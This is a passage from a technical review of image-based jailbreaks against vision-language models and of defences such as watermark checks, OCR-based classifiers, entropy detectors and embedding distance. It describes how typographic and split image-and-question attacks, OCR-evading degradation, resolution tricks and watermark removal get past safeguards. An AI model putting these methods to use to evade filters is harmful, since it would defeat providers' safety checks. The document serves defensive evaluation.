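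The last of these results is the closest to the case of a harmful request split between a picture and a harmless-sounding question. But the claim covers difficult requests in general and compares Astra only with an older model, so it doesn't show how often attacks with images succeed. In an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The same caution applies to tests with images.

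### Why the rates cannot be ranked together

The four studies used different requests and judges, and they did not measure the same outcome.

| Test | What the main rate measures | Judge | How the samples were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLJailbreakBench | Harmful answers | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Pairs that had beaten one model |
| MM-SafetyBench++ | Refusals of unsafe requests | GPT-5 mini | Older requests with new images and safe counterparts |
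| VE-Safety | Specific instructions drawn from the picture | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cases that need the picture |
| Azulay and colleagues | Clear and usable harmful answers | Panel of three models | HarmBench requests in several forms |

These differences can change the results even when the model and the attack are the same. In the original MM-SafetyBench study, drawings succeeded on 45.4% of requests to the smaller LLaVA-1.5. Zhang, He and colleagues measured 20.8% for the same model and type of picture, using a newer judge and possibly a different selection of categories. FigStep never succeeded on GPT-4o in the study by Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, but it succeeded on 6.6% of requests in VE-Safety.

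The rates differ even without an attack. When Cui and colleagues tested UltraBreak, GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 24% of the undisguised requests, compared with 0.6% in VE-Safety. Since neither figure involves an attack, most of the difference must come from the requests themselves and how the studies judged the answers.

Subtracting a refusal rate from 100% also doesn't give the attack success rate. On MM-SafetyBench++, Qwen2.5-VL failed to refuse an average of about 79% of the unsafe requests across the six categories when the scene had no writing. Yet Zhang, He and colleagues report an attack success rate of 41%, apparently for the same model. Many of the answers that weren't refusals must have been too vague or irrelevant to count as harmful.

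Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons across studies because the models receive the same requests and the same judge assesses their responses. Even then, which model appears safer can depend on the attack. With five attempts, Azulay and colleagues' visual cipher succeeded on 97.5% of requests to Gemini 3 Flash and 40.9% of those to Claude Haiku 4.5. With FigStep, the rates were 10.1% and 45.9%.

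## What a watermark can and cannot show

Many of the attack images in these tests came from image generators, some of which hide a signal called a watermark in every picture they make. A company that runs a vision-language model could check uploaded files for watermarks and treat marked images with suspicion. But a watermark is evidence of how someone made an image, not of what they want to do with it. A generated film poster carries the same watermark whether the user wants advice on its colours or is trying to trick the model into revealing the film's ending.

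### How a generator adds a mark and a detector finds it

*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) traces the word "watermark" to thirteenth-century Italian papermaking, when wires in the mould left thin lines in the sheet. Digital watermarks followed in the early 1990s, mainly to protect media from illegal copying. Interest returned around 2020 as generative models spread.

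Google's SynthID-Image watermark has been applied to over ten billion images and video frames, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). After the generator makes a picture, a separate neural network, the encoder, slightly changes the pixel values in a pattern that depends on the picture. The pattern can carry a payload, a string of bits that identifies, for example, which model made the image. To check a picture for the mark, a second network, the decoder, calculates a score without needing the original or the prompt. The higher the score, the more likely the picture is to carry the mark.

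Developers train the two networks together. In slightly simplified notation, they look for the encoder $f$ and decoder $g$ that solve

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $f(x)$ is its marked copy, and $\tau$ is a random everyday change, such as compression or cropping. The loss $\ell$ is large when the decoder is wrong, so the first term grows when the decoder misses a mark and the second grows when it detects one that isn't there. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many pictures and changes. The condition on the right keeps the mark invisible by limiting $d$, the visible difference between $x$ and $f(x)$, to at most $\varepsilon$.

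The score becomes a yes-or-no answer only when someone sets a threshold. Gowal and colleagues recommend comparing each upload with a reference set of $n$ pictures known to be unmarked. If $k$ of them score at least as high as the upload, then

$$p=\frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

If four of 9,999 reference pictures score at least as high as the upload, $p$ is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. A detector that reports a mark only when $p$ is 0.1% or less will wrongly flag at most 0.1% of unmarked pictures on average, as long as the reference pictures resemble the real uploads. The operator can also let the detector abstain when a score is unclear.

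Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version for Google's partners, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday change. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.98% of the marks after changes of random strength and 99.72% after the strongest ones. The next best system, WAM, found 90.62% and 83.37%. Google was testing its own product, and the changes did not include deliberate attempts to remove the mark. The test also left out the images that are hardest to mark invisibly, such as logos with few colours and sparse drawings. Google can choose not to mark nearly uniform images, which could matter for pictures of writing on a plain background.

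A defender also needs access to the decoder. In 2025, Google offered its verification service only to trusted testers, so another company could not simply run the check on every upload.

### Marks built into generation, and signed metadata

Other methods add the mark while the generator is making the picture. In a diffusion model, a secret key can influence the random starting noise. To check a picture, the detector runs the process backwards to estimate that noise, then tests whether it fits the key. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes recent versions in which the key determines only whether each number in the noise is positive or negative. Researchers call these marks "undetectable" because nobody without the key can efficiently tell marked pictures from unmarked ones.

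Wang and colleagues argue that a mark added after an image is generated is easy to remove if it is faint enough to be invisible. Gowal and colleagues chose that method anyway, because one encoder can mark the output of all Google's present and future generators. A built-in mark depends on the design of a particular generator, and running the generation process backwards to detect the mark can take a lot of computation. Both the computation and the number of different detectors matter to a company that screens every upload.

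Unlike a watermark, provenance metadata is attached to the file and doesn't change the pixels. The main standard, C2PA, uses a signed record called a manifest, which lists how the image was made and edited. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that a valid signature proves that nobody has changed the record since it was signed with a particular key. It doesn't prove that the record is true or complete.

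| | Mark added afterwards | Mark built into generation | Signed metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Pixels | Starting noise, and through it the pixels | A record attached to the file |
| How to check it | Run a decoder network | Estimate the starting noise and test it with a key | Verify a digital signature |
| Which images can have it | Output of any generator | Output of generators adapted for it | Any image, including photographs |
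| Common cause of loss | Heavy editing | Heavy editing | Software that drops or rewrites the metadata |
| Example | SynthID-Image | The PRC watermark | C2PA |

An image's metadata and watermark can contradict each other. An image may carry a generator's watermark and a valid manifest that mentions only editing, since the C2PA specification doesn't require signers to disclose that AI made the image. Nemecek and colleagues built such cases from 500 generated images using Pixel Seal, a Meta watermark with a 256-bit payload. They counted the watermark as present if at least 192 bits (75%) were correct.

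Random guessing would get about 128 bits right. If every bit were a fair coin toss, 192 correct bits would be eight standard deviations above that, and false positives would be almost impossible. But Gowal and colleagues caution that bits decoded from real images don't behave this way, so a defender should set the threshold using real unmarked pictures.

When Nemecek and colleagues checked the manifest and watermark together, they classified all 3,500 test images correctly. The test was fairly easy, because they had made all the watermarks and manifests themselves and applied only mild changes, such as compression and a small crop. A joint check can expose an incomplete account of where an image came from, but it can't distinguish a jailbreak from an advertisement whose designer failed to mention AI.

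### Marks in generated text

A language model that writes the text of an attack can also leave a watermark in its choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) describes a widely known method. Before the model picks each token (a word or part of a word), the previous token seeds a random number generator that divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The model then raises the scores of the green tokens slightly, so it picks them more often than chance would predict.

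The detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. It needs the rule for making the lists, but not the language model. It then calculates

$$z=\frac{g-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $g$ is the number of green ones, and $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. In unmarked text, about $\gamma T$ tokens should be green by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of that number, so $z$ measures how many standard deviations the count lies above the expected value.

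In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a marked text has 36 tokens, 28 of them green, and a quarter of the vocabulary is on the green list. Chance would give nine green tokens, so

$$z=\frac{28-9}{\sqrt{36\times0.25\times0.75}}\approx7.3$$

The probability of so many green tokens in unmarked text is less than one in ten billion. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest reporting a watermark when $z$ is above 4, a threshold that would wrongly flag about three in 100,000 unmarked texts.

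In their test with 200-token texts, this threshold caught 98.4% of marked texts. Most of the misses occurred when the model had little choice of words, such as when it was repeating a memorised passage. Almost any writer would continue "The quick brown fox" in the same way, so the model can't mark the text through its choice of words there.

Watermarks are also hard to detect in short texts. If half the vocabulary is green, a 12-token text has a $z$ of at most 3.5, even if every token is green. The typed part of a jailbreak may be only a sentence or two. FigStep's typed text needs no language model, and people can run *IDEATOR*'s attacker model, MiniGPT-4, without a watermark.

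Marked text may nevertheless become more common. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text. Questions that honest users ask Claude to translate or tidy up before pasting them into another service would then also be marked.

### Why most marked uploads are harmless

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 images, of which 1,000 are part of an attack. Assume also that 30% of the attack images and 10% of the harmless ones carry a watermark, and that the detector makes no mistakes.

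| | Attack images | Harmless images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 300 | 99,900 | 100,200 |
| Unmarked | 700 | 899,100 | 899,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the service flags every marked image, only 300 of its 100,200 flags (0.3%) are correct. That is three times the base rate of 0.1%, so the mark carries some information in this example. But a reviewer would have to look at about 334 flagged images to find one attack, and the check would miss 700 attacks. Unmarked images are only slightly safer than average, since 0.08% of them are attacks.

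A better detector would not help much. Even if every attack image carried a watermark and the detector found them all, only 1,000 of the 100,900 flagged images, or about 1%, would be attacks. The share is so low because many harmless images also carry a watermark, and the detector correctly flags them.

Detector errors slightly increase the number of harmless images flagged. At the 0.1% false positive rate in Google's test, the detector would wrongly flag about 900 of the 899,100 harmless images that have no watermark. This adds little to the 99,900 that have one, but it is three times the number of marked attacks.

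The result depends on the ratio between the share of attack images that carry a watermark and the share of harmless images that do, here 30% to 10%. A flag multiplies the odds of an attack by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 999 become 3 to 999. For half of the flags to be right, the ratio would have to be 999. A ratio anywhere near that is implausible unless honest users hardly ever upload generated images to the service.

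The shares of 30% and 10% are assumptions. Gowal et al., Nemecek et al. and Wang et al. measured how well a detector reads marks or recognises misleading ones, but none tested a watermark as a filter for jailbreaks. A provider could estimate the shares by running a detector on a random sample of ordinary uploads and on images from confirmed attacks. If the two shares are similar, the mark is useless even as one signal among several.

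### Attack images without a mark

Several kinds of attack image would never have carried a mark in the first place:

- **Rendered text.** FigStep uses no image generator, so nothing marks its pictures.
- **Real pictures.** The diagrams and floor plans in VE-Safety came from the real world, and a photograph altered along gradients has no generator's mark either.
- **Pictures from a local generator.** People who run an open generator on their own computers decide whether it marks its output. Nemecek and colleagues switched off the built-in mark of Stable Diffusion XL so that it wouldn't interfere with their experiment.
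- **Pictures from a service that doesn't mark its output.** Rijsbosch and colleagues, whose survey Nemecek and colleagues cite, found adequate watermarking in only 38% of AI image generators, and labelling in the style of C2PA in 18%.

The 38% is a share of generators. The share of marked images in circulation could be much higher or lower, because a single large service can produce more pictures than hundreds of small ones. Whether an attack image is marked depends on which generator the attacker chooses. MM-SafetyBench used Stable Diffusion, which anyone can run locally.

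Composite images, such as those in HADES and CS-DJ, are harder to classify. If one part came from a generator that marks its output, only that part would contain the mark. Gowal and colleagues list such partial marks among the problems that still need work.

### What European law requires

More generators now have to mark their output because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers of systems that generate or manipulate images, video, audio or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial, using methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable". Systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's material are exempt, as are some systems used in law enforcement.

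The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, gave systems already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's guide *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). A summary by another firm, Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, gives 2 February 2027 as the date for making watermark detection interoperable. That date matters to defenders because an outside company can check for marks only if it can read them.

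Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with Article 50 of the EU AI Act. Hamit (2026) reports in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that about 190 companies and organisations had signed the code by the end of July. The code generally calls for several layers of marking, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission confirms transparency code of practice as adequate*, so one image may carry both a watermark and signed metadata. Violating Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

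The duty applies to whoever provides the generator, including providers outside the EU that offer it there. Article 50 doesn't require a company that receives an uploaded image to look for a mark. The law also can't add marks to existing pictures or to the output of older generators that people already run at home.

If providers comply, a mark could become even less useful for finding attacks. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the share of harmless uploads with a mark rises from 10% to 30%, while attackers keep using the same tools. The service would then flag 300,000 images, 300 of them attacks, which is the same proportion as among all uploads. If the harmless share rose further, a marked image would be less likely than an unmarked one to be an attack, because honest users would be more likely than attackers to use ordinary commercial generators.

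### Removed and forged marks

People can also remove watermarks on purpose. Nemecek and colleagues cite a 2024 competition in which the winning system stripped several kinds of watermark while keeping image quality high, and a proof that generative models can remove a broad class of invisible marks. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks on SynthID-Image difficult and expensive. They trained and tested it against some removal methods, but their published detection rates cover only everyday changes.

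Forgery is the opposite problem, in which someone puts a generator's mark on content that the generator didn't make. Wang and colleagues explain that when a mark is built into the starting noise, a forger can transfer it from a single marked picture to a real photograph or a newly generated picture.

The SemBind defence ties the mark to the picture's content, so that the mark should fail when someone moves it to another picture. In tests by Wang and colleagues, SemBind still accepted up to 55.0% of forgeries on photographs and up to 46.2% on new pictures. Their own system, Tripwire-WM, also stores a short description of the picture in the starting noise. If the description doesn't match the picture, the detector rejects the image as a forgery. Tripwire-WM accepted no forged photographs and at most 1.8% of forged new pictures, while accepting at least 99% of genuine marked images.

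Those results come from the system's developers and assume that the forger can't send test images to the detector and that the network producing the descriptions stays secret. A public checking service would break the first assumption. Detecting forgeries is difficult. One older detector caught between 20% and 24% of forgeries on new pictures and raised a false alarm on at least 96.8% of genuine images that had been blurred.

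For a jailbreak filter, watermark removal is a bigger concern than forgery, because an attacker gains nothing by adding a mark that draws attention. Forgery would mainly hurt honest users. If a service blocked marked images, someone could forge a mark on a news photograph to keep others from asking about it.

Gowal and colleagues explored another option, in which the owner of a generator stores a compact description of every picture it makes and searches them for close matches to an upload. This may recognise a picture after its watermark is gone, but it produces more false positives as the collection grows. It also works only for pictures from that generator, and a match still only shows where the picture came from.

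### Detectors that need no mark

Some detectors look for signs of generation in the picture itself, such as distorted details or implausible lighting. They could in principle recognise output from local generators and from services that don't mark their images. Gowal and colleagues consider these detectors generally less reliable than watermarks. Google has an interest in that conclusion, but recent results for one type of detector support it.

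*Typographic Attack Against VLM-Based AI-Generated Image Detection* (Lee, Kim and Lee, September 2026) tested whether vision-language models could tell real images from generated ones, before and after writing was laid over them. Some were general commercial models, and others were specially trained for the task. The table shows the results in per cent for one test set of 1,250 real and 1,250 generated images. The last two columns give the share of correctly recognised generated images that passed as real once the writing was added.

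| Detector | Real images recognised | Generated images recognised | Passed as real with random words | Passed as real with misleading writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.2 | 48.7 | 3.9 | 57.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.9 | 41.8 | 6.9 | 40.2 |
| Ivy-xDetector | 85.7 | 80.9 | 21.5 | 77.5 |
| Veritas++ | 99.3 | 40.4 | 25.4 | 78.6 |

Without any writing, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 missed more than half of the generated images. With misleading writing, GPT-5.4 would recognise only about 21% of them, assuming the writing didn't correct any earlier mistakes. Random words of the same length and appearance had much less effect, so the meaning of the writing mattered more than the pixels it covered.

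Writing on real images could also make models judge them to be generated. The most effective version changed the answer for 79.5% of the images that GPT-5.4 had recognised as real and 97.4% of those that Claude Sonnet 5 had. In 42 of 48 comparisons, Lee and colleagues found that models were easier to mislead when they reasoned before answering. In a smaller test with three sizes of one open model, the larger versions were better at recognising unaltered images overall but often easier to mislead.

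These results apply to detectors that can read. A detector that examines only pixel statistics wouldn't understand the writing, although it might have other weaknesses. The distinction matters for typographic attacks because their images already contain writing. Even random words made Ivy-xDetector and Veritas++ accept as real more than a fifth of the images they had recognised as generated, so an attacker could unintentionally mislead such a detector.

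The labels these detectors assign, "real" and "fake", also don't fit typographic images. A list heading on a white background, for example, is neither a photograph nor the output of an image generator. To find out whether it carries a harmful request, a defender has to extract the words with OCR and read them.

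## Analysing the writing inside images

An OCR check examines the words in an image, however the image was made. It therefore works on rendered pages such as those of FigStep, which carry no watermark. It also needs no access to the target model's weights.

### Reading the picture and the question together

In the basic check, a text detector finds the writing in the image, and an OCR program transcribes it. The service then joins the transcript to the user's typed question, and a classifier checks whether the combined text is a request for something forbidden. The classifier can be a small language model trained for moderation, such as Meta's Llama Guard.

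Suppose a model may discuss films but must not reveal the ending of one new release. A user uploads a picture of the film's title and types, "How does the film named here end?" A filter that checks the title and the question separately passes both, because the title is harmless on its own and the question names no film. A classifier can detect the request only by reading them together. MM-SafetyBench splits its requests similarly. The typed text also matters for FigStep, because it shows whether the user wants the model to act on the writing in the image or translate it.

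A simple search for dangerous words easily finds the writing. *DIVA* (2026), a study of attacks on models that write their answers by diffusion, ran OCR on HADES images and found the harmful keyword in every one. Adding computed noise to the images did not change the transcript. But the keywords include "beat", "steal" and "gun", and a list containing "beat" would also flag harmless text such as recipes. According to *DIVA*, a useful check would have to consider the transcript, the picture and the prompt together, which existing systems don't support. A second vision-language model could try to do this as a judge, but it would require another model call for each upload, and the attack might work on the judge too.

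*TYPO* (2026) tested a check that combines OCR with Llama Guard. It missed 9% of images in which harmful text appeared in its standard form, but up to 81% when the text was presented differently and people could still read it. Of two filters that judge the image as a whole, one based on CLIP missed 95% of the attack images and flagged 1% of harmless ones, while Q16 missed 78% and flagged 7%.

The images in that test came from a commercial image generator, not from uploads to a vision-language model, so there was no separate question to combine with the transcript. *TYPO* also doesn't report how many harmless images the OCR check flagged. Without that number, the 9% is hard to interpret, since a classifier that flagged nearly all writing would miss very little.

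The transcript should go to the classifier but should not replace the image in the target model's input. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) tested instructions planted in 89 documents. Models carried them out 70.96% of the time when they received the original text, 41.80% when they received an OCR transcript, and 1.11% when they received the page as an image. Replacing images with transcripts could therefore make planted instructions far more effective.

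Those documents were prompt injections, so the low rate for images is less reassuring about jailbreaks, where the user always wants the model to follow the writing. When the user explicitly permitted the action in the document, a Gemini model carried it out every time, whether the action was written as text or shown in an image.

OCR errors may not be a serious problem. In the same study, correcting them in the planted instructions raised the rate at which models carried out those instructions by only 3.33 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. A classifier built on a language model can probably also classify an imperfect transcript correctly, whereas a keyword search misses a word if one letter is wrong.

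### The entropy gap

Kao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Great Contradiction Showdown*, propose a detector that doesn't read the writing at all. It relies on the fact that many attack images combine a picture with a panel of text, and that the two parts have very different pixel values. The detector measures the variety of these values by their entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{v=0}^{255}p_v\log_2 p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of pixels with brightness $v$, on a scale from 0 to 255. Entropy ranges from 0 bits for a region of a single shade to 8 bits for a region in which all 256 levels are equally common.

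The detector divides the image in two with a straight line and calculates the difference in entropy between the two parts. It repeats this calculation as it rotates the line through a half-turn in 30-degree steps. It keeps only the largest difference, which a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, uses to label the image as harmless or as an attack.

Consider a white panel with black writing that covers 10% of its area. Its entropy is

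$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx0.47\text{ bits}$$

If the rest of the image contains all 256 levels equally often, and the line falls exactly between the two regions, the gap is $8-0.47=7.53$ bits. A real photograph would usually have less than 8 bits, but the gap would still be large.

A holiday photograph with a white caption panel underneath produces the same gap. The calculation uses only pixel brightness, so it can't distinguish "Our week in Lisbon" from a harmful request. An image that consists entirely of writing can have a small gap even if the request is harmful. If black covers 10% of the top half and 5% of the bottom half, the entropies are 0.47 and 0.29 bits, a gap of only 0.18. A detector that looks for large gaps would probably miss a FigStep page.

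Kao and colleagues report results as the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack image scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.96 to 0.99 on five categories of HADES and 0.79 to 0.96 on five categories of MM-SafetyBench. On less conspicuous attack images they made themselves, it was 0.45 to 0.62, which is close to chance.

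The harmless images were 150 pictures from ImageNet, a collection used to train object recognition that consists mostly of ordinary photographs of animals and things. The test therefore gives little idea of how often the detector would flag slides, posters, screenshots or captioned photographs, the harmless uploads most likely to resemble HADES.

Kao and colleagues acknowledge that their detector is mainly suited to MM-SafetyBench and HADES, that many techniques could get around it, and that they developed it for images without common kinds of noise. When they added scattered black and white pixels to harmless images, it wrongly flagged 88.20% of them. A filter that adapts to the amount of noise reduced that rate to 0.40% and took about 50 milliseconds per image.

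They also offer a mathematical guarantee. If an attack alters a share $\alpha$ of the image and the defender accepts a probability $\delta$ of missing it, the number of random splits needed is

$$K=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha}\right\rceil$$

For an alteration of 10% of the image and a 5% chance of a miss, this gives 30 splits. However, the proof counts a split as a success if the line crosses the altered region, while the gap is largest when the line runs along the region's edge. The guarantee doesn't apply to the tested version because it uses a few fixed angles instead of 30 random splits.

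The detector would still be valuable if avoiding it made attacks much weaker, and Kao and colleagues argue from information theory that it does. Their experiments support this only in part. On Gemini, HADES succeeded on 25% of requests on average and the less conspicuous images succeeded on 17%, but on GPT-4o both succeeded on about 1%.

### The distance between an image and its text

A vision-language model has to recognise writing before it can follow it. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, published in April, asked whether a separate model could estimate how well this works. They used embedding models, which turn both texts and images into vectors so that similar content ends up close together. For a text $p$ and an image $I$ of the same text, they measured

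$$d(p,I)=\left\lVert\frac{v_I}{\lVert v_I\rVert}-\frac{v_p}{\lVert v_p\rVert}\right\rVert_2$$

where $v_I$ and $v_p$ are the vectors of the image and the text. Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction, so the distance is 0 when both point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

The study rendered 1,000 attack prompts as black text on a white background at twelve font sizes and sent them to four models, with the providers' extra filters switched off. At the smallest size, the success rate ranged from 0.3% on GPT-4o to 23.9% on Qwen3-VL-4B. The rate rose quickly as the text became legible, then levelled off at about 6% to 8% on GPT-4o and 73% to 76% on Mistral-Large-3. The judge counted an answer as a success if it contained any information useful to an attacker, even if it was full of warnings.

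Larger writing also brought the image closer to its text. With the embedding model JinaCLIP, the average distance fell from 1.265 at the smallest size to 1.090 at the largest. Depending on the target model, the correlation between distance and success was between −0.71 and −0.80 with JinaCLIP, and between −0.81 and −0.93 with a second embedding model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding. A correlation of −1 would mean that success rose in a straight line as distance fell.

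Each of these correlations uses only twelve points, one average per font size. The two smallest sizes, at which the models struggled to read the text, account for most of the effect. Without them, the published averages for JinaCLIP give correlations of about +0.2 for GPT-4o, +0.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, −0.1 for Mistral-Large-3 and −0.6 for Qwen3-VL-4B. Ten points are too few to conclude that the relationship reverses on Claude, but they suggest that distance predicts attack success poorly once the text is legible.

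Comparing different kinds of prompt leads to the same conclusion. The next table gives the average JinaCLIP distance and success rates (%) for images of prompts made by three automated methods and for a collection of other jailbreak prompts.

| Prompts | Distance | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | 1.07 | 0.0 | 12.9 | 58.1 | 38.7 |
| GCG | 1.09 | 4.9 | 11.4 | 74.7 | 72.9 |
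| TAP | 1.12 | 38.4 | 19.2 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Other jailbreak prompts | 1.13 | 2.2 | 21.0 | 73.7 | 37.5 |

Distance did not predict success here, as the rates do not fall from top to bottom. On GPT-4o, the prompts with the smallest distance never succeeded, and the most successful prompts had nearly the largest distance.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also blurred, rotated and otherwise altered the images. Attacks again tended to succeed less often as the distance grew, but there were exceptions. Moderate blur increased the distance slightly more than a 30-degree rotation, yet it barely affected the success rate on Mistral-Large-3, while the rotation cut it from 74.5% to 37.7%.

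A more basic problem with using the distance as a warning signal is that it mainly indicates whether writing is legible, and legible writing is not suspicious in itself. Balakrishnan and colleagues knew the text in each image because they had put it there, whereas a defender receives only the image. The defender could compare the image with an OCR transcript, but a clearly printed lunch menu would then also have a small distance. The study included no harmless images and tested no threshold for an alarm.

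It is also unclear whether an image's closeness to the text causes an attack to succeed, because font size changes both that distance and how visible the writing is. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues kept visibility constant in some of their tests but did not measure how well image and text match.

A more useful result for defenders from the April study is that the same prompts worked much better as typed text than as images on two of the four models. On GPT-4o, they succeeded 35.6% of the time as text and at most 7.7% as images, and the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 46.6% and 21.6%. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) suggests that safety training may have fixed the old weakness to text in images, and that an image may now make models more cautious, although it did not test this directly. On Qwen3-VL-4B, text and images were about equally effective, at 48.9% and 48.2%, so defenders can't assume that every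 model has improved in this way.

### Misleading labels and harmful requests

Researchers use the term "typographic attack" for two kinds of attack. In the first, writing in an image makes a model misjudge what it sees, as when a photograph of a cat carries the word "goose" and the model reports a goose. The user would want this error corrected. In the second, the writing contains a request that the model should refuse, but the model reads it correctly and does what the user wants.

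*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) addresses the first kind. Its defence asks the target model which pieces of writing in an image might affect its answer, and uses OCR to locate them. It makes two copies of the image and replaces those pieces in each copy with different words unrelated to the question or the picture. The model then answers the question for both copies. If the two answers agree, the defence returns that answer. If they disagree, or if one is a refusal, it returns the model's answer to the original image.

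Lu, Yin and Huang chose to replace the words after comparing several kinds of change. On 600 attacked images, the models answered 57.08% of questions correctly. Changing the writing's appearance, such as by using a new font or adding blur, raised accuracy to 64.64% on average. Changing or removing its meaning raised accuracy to 86.57%, close to the 88.92% the models reached on the same images without the misleading text.

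In the main test, which used 8,558 attacked images and four models, QuISE corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors the attacks caused and made 0.5% to 1.1% of the correct answers wrong. But it lowers accuracy on harmless questions that depend on the writing in an image, such as one about a street sign. On two sets of such questions, Qwen2.5-VL's score fell to about 80% of its original level.

In its present form, QuISE would not stop a jailbreak. Suppose the picture contains the heading "Events of the last scene" and the typed text asks the model to complete the list. QuISE might replace the heading with "clouds" in one copy and "chairs" in the other. The model would then write about clouds and about chairs, and because these answers differ, QuISE would return the original answer, which contains the film's ending. If the model refused instead, QuISE would still return the original answer. The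 rule treats the original answer as the safe default, but in a jailbreak that is the answer to withhold.

Parts of the method could still be useful. Its first stage identifies which writing influences the answer, so a classifier could focus on that writing and ignore, for example, a shop sign in the background. A defender could also compare the answers for the original image and its edited copies. If the harmful content disappears when the writing changes, the writing probably contained the request. Lu and colleagues did not test either use on harmful requests, and the second would require several extra model calls per upload.

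*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the influence of writing on the vision encoder. The encoder contains many attention heads, small units that each combine information from different parts of the image. The method adds text to 1,280 unlabelled images at known positions and measures how strongly each head's output depends on those positions compared with the rest of the image. It then suppresses the heads whose dependence on the text is unusually high for their layer. Finding these heads takes less than a minute on one data-centre GPU but requires the model's weights.

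The gains were large on CLIP alone. One version recognised the object in 53.4% of a set of misleadingly labelled photographs before the change and 76.2% after it. In seven complete vision-language models, average accuracy on questions about such images rose by only 0.01 to 1.73 percentage points. One reason may be that these models use the vectors for all parts of the image, so information about the writing can reach the language model by many routes. Liu, Ye and colleagues also had to use a cruder intervention on the complete models, setting the output of the selected heads to zero.

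Even a version that worked well on complete models would be a doubtful defence against jailbreaks. It would stop a model from reading harmful requests in images, but also from reading harmless text such as an invoice. It may even make recent models less safe. GPT-5 refused more of the unsafe requests in MM-SafetyBench++ when the picture contained writing, so suppressing the writing could remove the cue that led the model to refuse.

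### Writing that the OCR and the model read differently

An OCR check works only if the transcript contains what the target model reads. In *TYPO*, the share missed rose from 9% to 81% on images that people could still read. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (2026) found a similar mismatch: degraded pages could get past the safety training of vision-language models even though a standard OCR program read only 65.9% of the words correctly. Embedding distance may also be unreliable as an alarm, because degradation usually increases the distance, which would make such a page look less dangerous.

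Resolution can change what a model reads. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on 300 images, each containing two overlaid texts. At 512 by 512 pixels, the models read one text correctly in 80.3% to 99.7% of images and the other in at most 1%. At 64 by 64 pixels, they never read the first text correctly and read the second correctly in 93.7% to 100% of images. Ten volunteers could read both texts in 96% of images at the higher resolution, so a human reviewer may see something different from what the model processes.

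Services often resize images before passing them to a model. A defender should therefore run OCR on the resized image that the model receives, and preferably on the original as well. A substantial difference between the two transcripts is a reason to inspect the image more closely, although stamps and watermarks on old documents can also cause differences.

How well a model reads does not by itself predict how easily writing can mislead it. In *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025), smaller models often copied the writing in an image exactly but were less likely to act on it. A defender therefore has to set the strictness of an OCR check by testing the model with the check in place, not from a reading benchmark.

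### Meaning carried by pictures and symbols

OCR has nothing to extract when a scene conveys the request without words. *Reading Scene States* (2026) tested filters against such an attack on Qwen3-VL-8B. ShieldGemma 2, Google's model for recognising unsafe images, blocked 21.81% of the pictures. Filters that read only the typed question, including Llama Guard 3, had even lower block rates. The pictures and questions looked mostly harmless separately, and the harm arose when the model worked out what the scene implied.

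Symbols cause a related problem. An OCR program might correctly recognise every symbol in the visual cipher that Azulay and colleagues tested and still produce a transcript that a classifier can't interpret. A caption can help with an ordinary scene by giving the classifier text to consider alongside the question, but it is of little use for diagrams such as those in VE-Safety, because a short description can't replace them.

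### Harmless documents about harmful subjects

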